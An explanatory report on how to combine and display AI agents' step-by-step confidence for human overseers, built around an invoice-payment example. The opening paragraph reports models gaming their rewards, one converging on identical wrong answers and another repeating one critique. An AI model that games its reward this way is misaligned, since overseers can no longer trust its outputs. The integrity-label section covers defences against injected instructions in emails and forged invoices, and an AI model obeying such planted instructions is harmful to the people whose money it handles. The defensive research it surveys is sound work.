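Misleading agreement can also come from the models themselves. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 attempts, it improved at first but collapsed after 150 updates. It had learned to give identical wrong answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it repeated one critique many times, which raised that reward while its reward for final outcomes fell. The fix was to have the grader check for repeated arguments first.

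### Integrity labels

In one computer security setting, the lowest value is the right one. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed giving data and programs integrity levels that indicate how far a system can trust them. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads data from a lower level drops to that level and can no longer change anything above it.

An integrity level indicates who could have influenced a value, not how likely the value is to be correct. One untrusted input is enough to give an attacker influence, and adding trusted inputs doesn't remove it. The result should therefore have the lowest level among its inputs, whether or not their errors are independent. An attacker can't raise that level by putting the same content on five untrusted pages, because all five are untrusted.

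*SPA* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents. A language model's output gets the lowest integrity level among its inputs and the information used to decide to run that step. A summary of a low-integrity email is therefore also low-integrity, so an attacker can't turn a malicious instruction into a trusted one by having a model rewrite it.

Labels can spread too far. If an agent reads one outside email, everything it writes afterwards may count as untrusted, so anyone who can send it a message can stop it from acting. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes labelling a response by all its inputs as sound but possibly too conservative. A more permissive method finds the messages that influenced the response and generates it again from those alone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another solution, the Dual LLM pattern, in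 which one model plans the task without seeing untrusted content and an isolated second model reads that content.

*Trident* (2026) checks integrity separately for each part of an action, and its main example is also an invoice payment. The amount a model reads from the invoice is untrusted, but the payment rule accepts it up to a cap. The recipient must be trusted. A forged invoice could therefore cause an overpayment up to the cap, but it couldn't redirect the money to the forger's account, even if the agent were 99% confident it had read the account number correctly.

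## What overseers can understand and act on

Integrity rules can block a payment automatically, but an invoice below the company's confidence threshold goes to a person, who may have only a few minutes and a number to go on. The number's usefulness depends partly on how people reason about several uncertain things at once, and people tend to make the same mistake when they do this.

### How people judge combined events

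In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between betting on one event and betting on a series of events. For example, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most chose the seven draws, which succeed only 48% of the time. They made the opposite mistake when one red marble in seven draws was enough to win. Most preferred the 50% bet to seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which produce at least one red marble 52% of the time.

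People overestimate the chance that every required step succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts does, because their estimates stay too close to the probability for a single step or attempt. An overseer who sees confidence values between 0.80 and 0.99 for four invoice steps will probably think that confidence in the payment falls in that range too.

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and 85% of one group thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Costello and Watts (*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, 2017) note that this error has appeared reliably for over 40 years, at rates of 80% or more for some events, but is very rare for others. Beyth-Marom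 (*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies for different problems.

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports the experiment most like an invoice screen. Forty-one students watched a computer draw marbles from four boxes, estimated the share of coloured marbles in each, and then estimated the chance of particular draws from two boxes together. Half of the students could still see their single-box estimates on the screen, and they overestimated the combined probabilities by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for students who had to rely on memory. In a separate experiment, extra practice made little difference, with an average overestimate of 0.18 after one round of watching draws and 0.17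 after two.

Many students' answers fitted a weighted average that gave 80% of the weight to the lower probability and 20% to the higher. For the invoice's contract terms (0.80) and supplier match (0.90), that gives 0.82, which is above the ceiling of 0.80 and well above the product of 0.72. Showing the step confidences therefore helps, but the system should also multiply them.

### What displayed confidence does to decisions

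Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when correct advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence, but by only 2 points when these labels were reversed.

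The paper describes these cases as calibrated and miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes mislead people by reporting high confidence in a wrong answer. The experiment mostly shows how much people rely on the label.

Labels that are too low also do harm. Among people who started with a wrong answer and then got correct advice, most switched if the label was high, and most kept their wrong answer if it was low. An overseer who sees only the sum of doubts for a long trajectory, which is often close to 0, may therefore reject a lot of good work.

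People can learn to correct for a steady bias. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system was right, using only its confidence, and told them the answer each time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

| The system's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62 | 86 |
| Too high | 55 | 87 |
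| Too low | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42 | 69 |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated scores as with the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well. This is a problem for any rule that can rank cases backwards, as the minimum did for customer-service agents in telecom.

An accounts department would probably learn more slowly. Li and Steyvers gave feedback within seconds, whereas a company may discover a wrong payment weeks later or never. The scores in their study also separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer could reach 97% accuracy. Agents' confidence scores are rarely that informative.

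Even when people use confidence sensibly, their decisions may not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI system. A reviewer who sees only the same smudged scan as the invoice agent has the same difficulty, so it helps if the reviewer can phone the supplier or find the missing page of the contract. The paper also reports that the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance more than stated confidence did. Showing reviewers how often past payments with a similar score were right may therefore help.

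Longer explanations seem to help little. In experiments with 301 people, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 with or without an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Their confidence varied slightly with the system's certainty, averaging about 5.9 when it was high and 5.6 when it was low. The quality of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI partners, the partner's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers, and that this depended substantially on how good the explanation was.

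### Tests of steps and ranges

No published experiment seems to have tested whether overseers make better decisions when given a confidence for each step of an agent's work, or a range of probabilities for the whole task, though a few studies come close.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims made up of several facts, all of which had to be true for the claim to be true. Some participants saw only the AI system's final advice, while others worked through its intermediate answers and the documents behind them. The step-by-step version did not improve results overall, but it helped when the advice was misleading. Asking people to also judge how useful each document was made results worse, probably because the task became too demanding.

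*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent's full record of steps and screenshots. On a question about the cost of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts still ended with a wrong answer. The last study tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a list of steps does not necessarily make a decision easy to check.

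The timing of checks matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checking at chosen points during the task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An invoice reviewer could similarly confirm the supplier before the agent opens a contract under that supplier's name.

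The closest evidence on ranges comes from research on sets of answers. Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, and the list gets longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people did three classification tasks. Those with conformal lists were more accurate than those with fixed-length lists, even though both kinds contained the right answer equally often. This suggests that people can use a display whose width varies with uncertainty. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a list doesn't show which answers are more credible, and a range of probabilities with no central estimate has the same weakness.

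Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests labeling each step's confidence with the type of action taken, such as retrieval or calculation. An overseer could then learn, for example, that an agent's confidence tends to drop when it searches for documents. Mao proposes this as a diagnostic tool and does not include a test with users.

### How other institutions report uncertainty

Medical panels, climate scientists and intelligence analysts also report uncertain conclusions to people who must act on them, and none relies on a single probability.

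Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A panel rates the evidence for each outcome of a treatment separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and usually drops a level for each serious problem, such as biased studies or inconsistent results. The overall rating is the lowest among the outcomes the panel considers critical to the decision. For example, if strokes and dangerous bleeding are both critical outcomes, and the evidence that a drug prevents strokes is rated high but the evidence about bleeding is rated low, the overall rating is low.

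GRADE therefore uses a weakest-link rule, but only across the outcomes that the decision depends on. Several trials of the same outcome corroborate each other, so the panel assesses them together instead of using only the worst one. Problems with the evidence for one outcome add up, much like the sum of doubts. The ratings are also words, so the lowest one is harder to mistake for a success rate.

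The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale expresses probability, so "likely" means at least 66%. The confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the quality and amount of evidence and how well it agrees, and the panel warns its authors not to treat it as a probability. A 2015 US intelligence community directive on analytic standards makes a similar distinction and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

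In the invoice example, the 0.80 for the contract terms could come from the outcomes of 2,000 past invoices or from the agent's own guess. An overseer has much more reason to rely on it in the first case, but a report that gives only the probability doesn't show which case applies.

The two organisations also define their words differently. In the intelligence standards, "likely" means 55% to 80%, which covers the invoice's whole range of 64% to 80%. On the IPCC's scale, 64% falls just short of "likely". A company that uses such words should print the numbers next to them.

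Engineers who write safety cases have often tried to calculate a single number for confidence in their arguments. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a dozen proposed methods for doing this, including some based on Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory. The proposals relied mostly on worked examples with plausible results. Graydon and Holloway changed those examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Calculation may still work, but a plausible result on one example, including the invoice, is weak evidence for a rule.

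Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025 with a safety case's argument that an advanced AI model lacks the ability to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence in the argument's parts, but trying to do so showed them where the argument needed work. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had a panel of language models give estimates, compare reasons and revise. This makes the process more transparent, but the models' errors may not be independent.

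### What each rule explains

The four rules also differ in what an overseer can do with their results:

| Rule | Result for the invoice | Use to the overseer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.80, from the contract terms | Shows which step to check first | The other three doubts |
| Product | 0.677 | Estimates the risk of a wrong payment | Which step to check |
| Dempster–Shafer | Belief 0.677, plausibility 1 | Separates missing evidence from evidence of a fault | How often such payments are right |
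| Bayesian updating | 0.677, and the result after each possible check | Shows which check could change the decision | Error rates, unless the company has measured them |

The weakest-link rule gives overseers the simplest instruction, which is to correct the least certain step, but that step isn't always the best one to correct. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested this by intervening at every step of 1,864 agent trajectories with four kinds of automated help, running the trajectory to the end each time. For one kind of help, they ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much the help improved the result. Even with the best of 14 uncertainty measures, the typical correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Still, the most uncertain step by that measure was the best place to intervene more often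 than a random step was.

The weakest step is probably a better guide for checking an invoice than for the tasks that Li and colleagues used. In those tasks, a correction changes everything the agent does afterwards, and an early mistake may be beyond repair by the time the agent becomes uncertain. Checking one of an invoice's four parts doesn't change the others. But a person can still miss the real weak point if that step is overconfident.

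Dempster–Shafer theory is most useful when the reason for doubt affects what to do next. If the agent's 0.20 of doubt about the contract terms comes from a missing page, the reviewer should look for it. If the doubt comes from a clause that seems to forbid the charge, the reviewer should read that clause. If two sources conflict, the reviewer should find out which is wrong. But an overseer could easily mistake the interval of 0.677 to 1 for a range of success rates. Plain sentences such as "one page of the contract is missing" would convey the reason for doubt with less risk of confusion.

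The company can use Bayesian updating to work out in advance how a further check might change its confidence. Suppose a second, independent tool can examine the contract terms, with a likelihood ratio of 4 if it approves them and 1/4 if it doesn't. Approval would raise confidence in the terms from 0.80 to 0.94 and in the payment from 0.677 to 0.80, above the company's threshold of 0.75. Rejection would lower confidence in the payment to 0.42. Even a perfect check of the amount would raise confidence in the payment only to 0.71, and a perfect check of the arithmetic only to 0.68, so neither could change the decision to involve a person unless it found an error.

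### The same risk can call for different action

Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent may be equally likely to make either mistake, but it can close the file and can't take back the email. They therefore recommend judging oversight by *intervention advantage*, an idea they take from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*. The advantage of an intervention $i$, given the history $h$ of the task so far, is:

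$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{intervene}, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

Here $U$ is the value of the final result minus all costs, and $E$ means the expected value. An intervention is worthwhile if its advantage is above 0.

For example, two $1,000 payments might each have a 68% chance of being right. A review costs $5 and, for simplicity, finds every error. The first payment goes to a regular supplier, who would correct a mistake on the next invoice at a cost of $10 in staff time. The expected loss without a review is 0.32 × $10 = $3.20, so the review has an advantage of −$1.80 and isn't worth it. The second payment goes to a new foreign account, from which the company couldn't recover the money. The expected loss is $320, so the review has an advantage of $315 and is worth it. Both decisions stay the same across the range of 64% to 80%, where the advantage is between −$3.00 and −$1.40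 for the first payment and between $195 and $355 for the second.

Risk can also be a poor guide to what to do, because help can't fix some failures. Zhang and colleagues replayed household tasks in ALFWorld from the same point with different actions, such as continuing, handing over to an expert or giving up. Among cases with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. Recalibration couldn't separate the two groups, because it preserves the order of the scores. In one test, it cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

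Training the monitor to predict the value of the intervention instead of the risk of failure did improve them. With everything else the same, the average loss compared with the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a separate test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller that had learned from the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that responded to failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the help was weaker.

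Intervening too early can waste effort or do damage. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that automated critics made results worse for agents that usually succeeded, and improved them by only 1 to 3 percentage points for agents that usually failed.

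These helpers were programs, but the same trade-off applies to people. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments and blocks 5% of correct ones. Out of 100 invoices at 68% confidence, the reviewer catches about 29 wrong payments and blocks 3 or 4 correct ones. Out of 100 invoices at 99% confidence, the reviewer catches about 1 wrong payment and blocks about 5 correct ones. Reviewing the second group makes sense only if a wrong payment costs much more than a delayed one.

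### A report for the invoice

A report that draws on this evidence could fit on one line:

**Chance that the payment is right: 68%. Range: 64% to 80%. Weakest step: contract terms.**

The 68% is the product of the four step confidences, which is the best single estimate if the steps fail independently. Without it, the reviewer would have to combine the numbers mentally and would probably overestimate the result. About one in three payments with this score should be wrong. Since 68% is below the company's 75% threshold, the invoice goes to a person.

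The range covers every way the steps' failures could overlap. Here it includes the threshold, so records of which steps tend to fail together could change the decision. A range of 55% to 70% would exclude the threshold, so the records wouldn't affect the decision. A reviewer who mainly fears a wrong payment should use the 64%. The range doesn't allow for errors in the step confidences.

The reviewer should start with the weakest step, provided the agent can't leave a step off the list. If the contract forbids the charge, the payment is wrong and the reviewer can stop there. If the contract clearly allows it, the reported confidence changes to 85%, with a range of 84% to 90%, and the supplier match becomes the weakest step. The whole range is then above the threshold, so the company can pay unless it couldn't recover the money afterward. In that case, the reviewer should check the supplier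 first.
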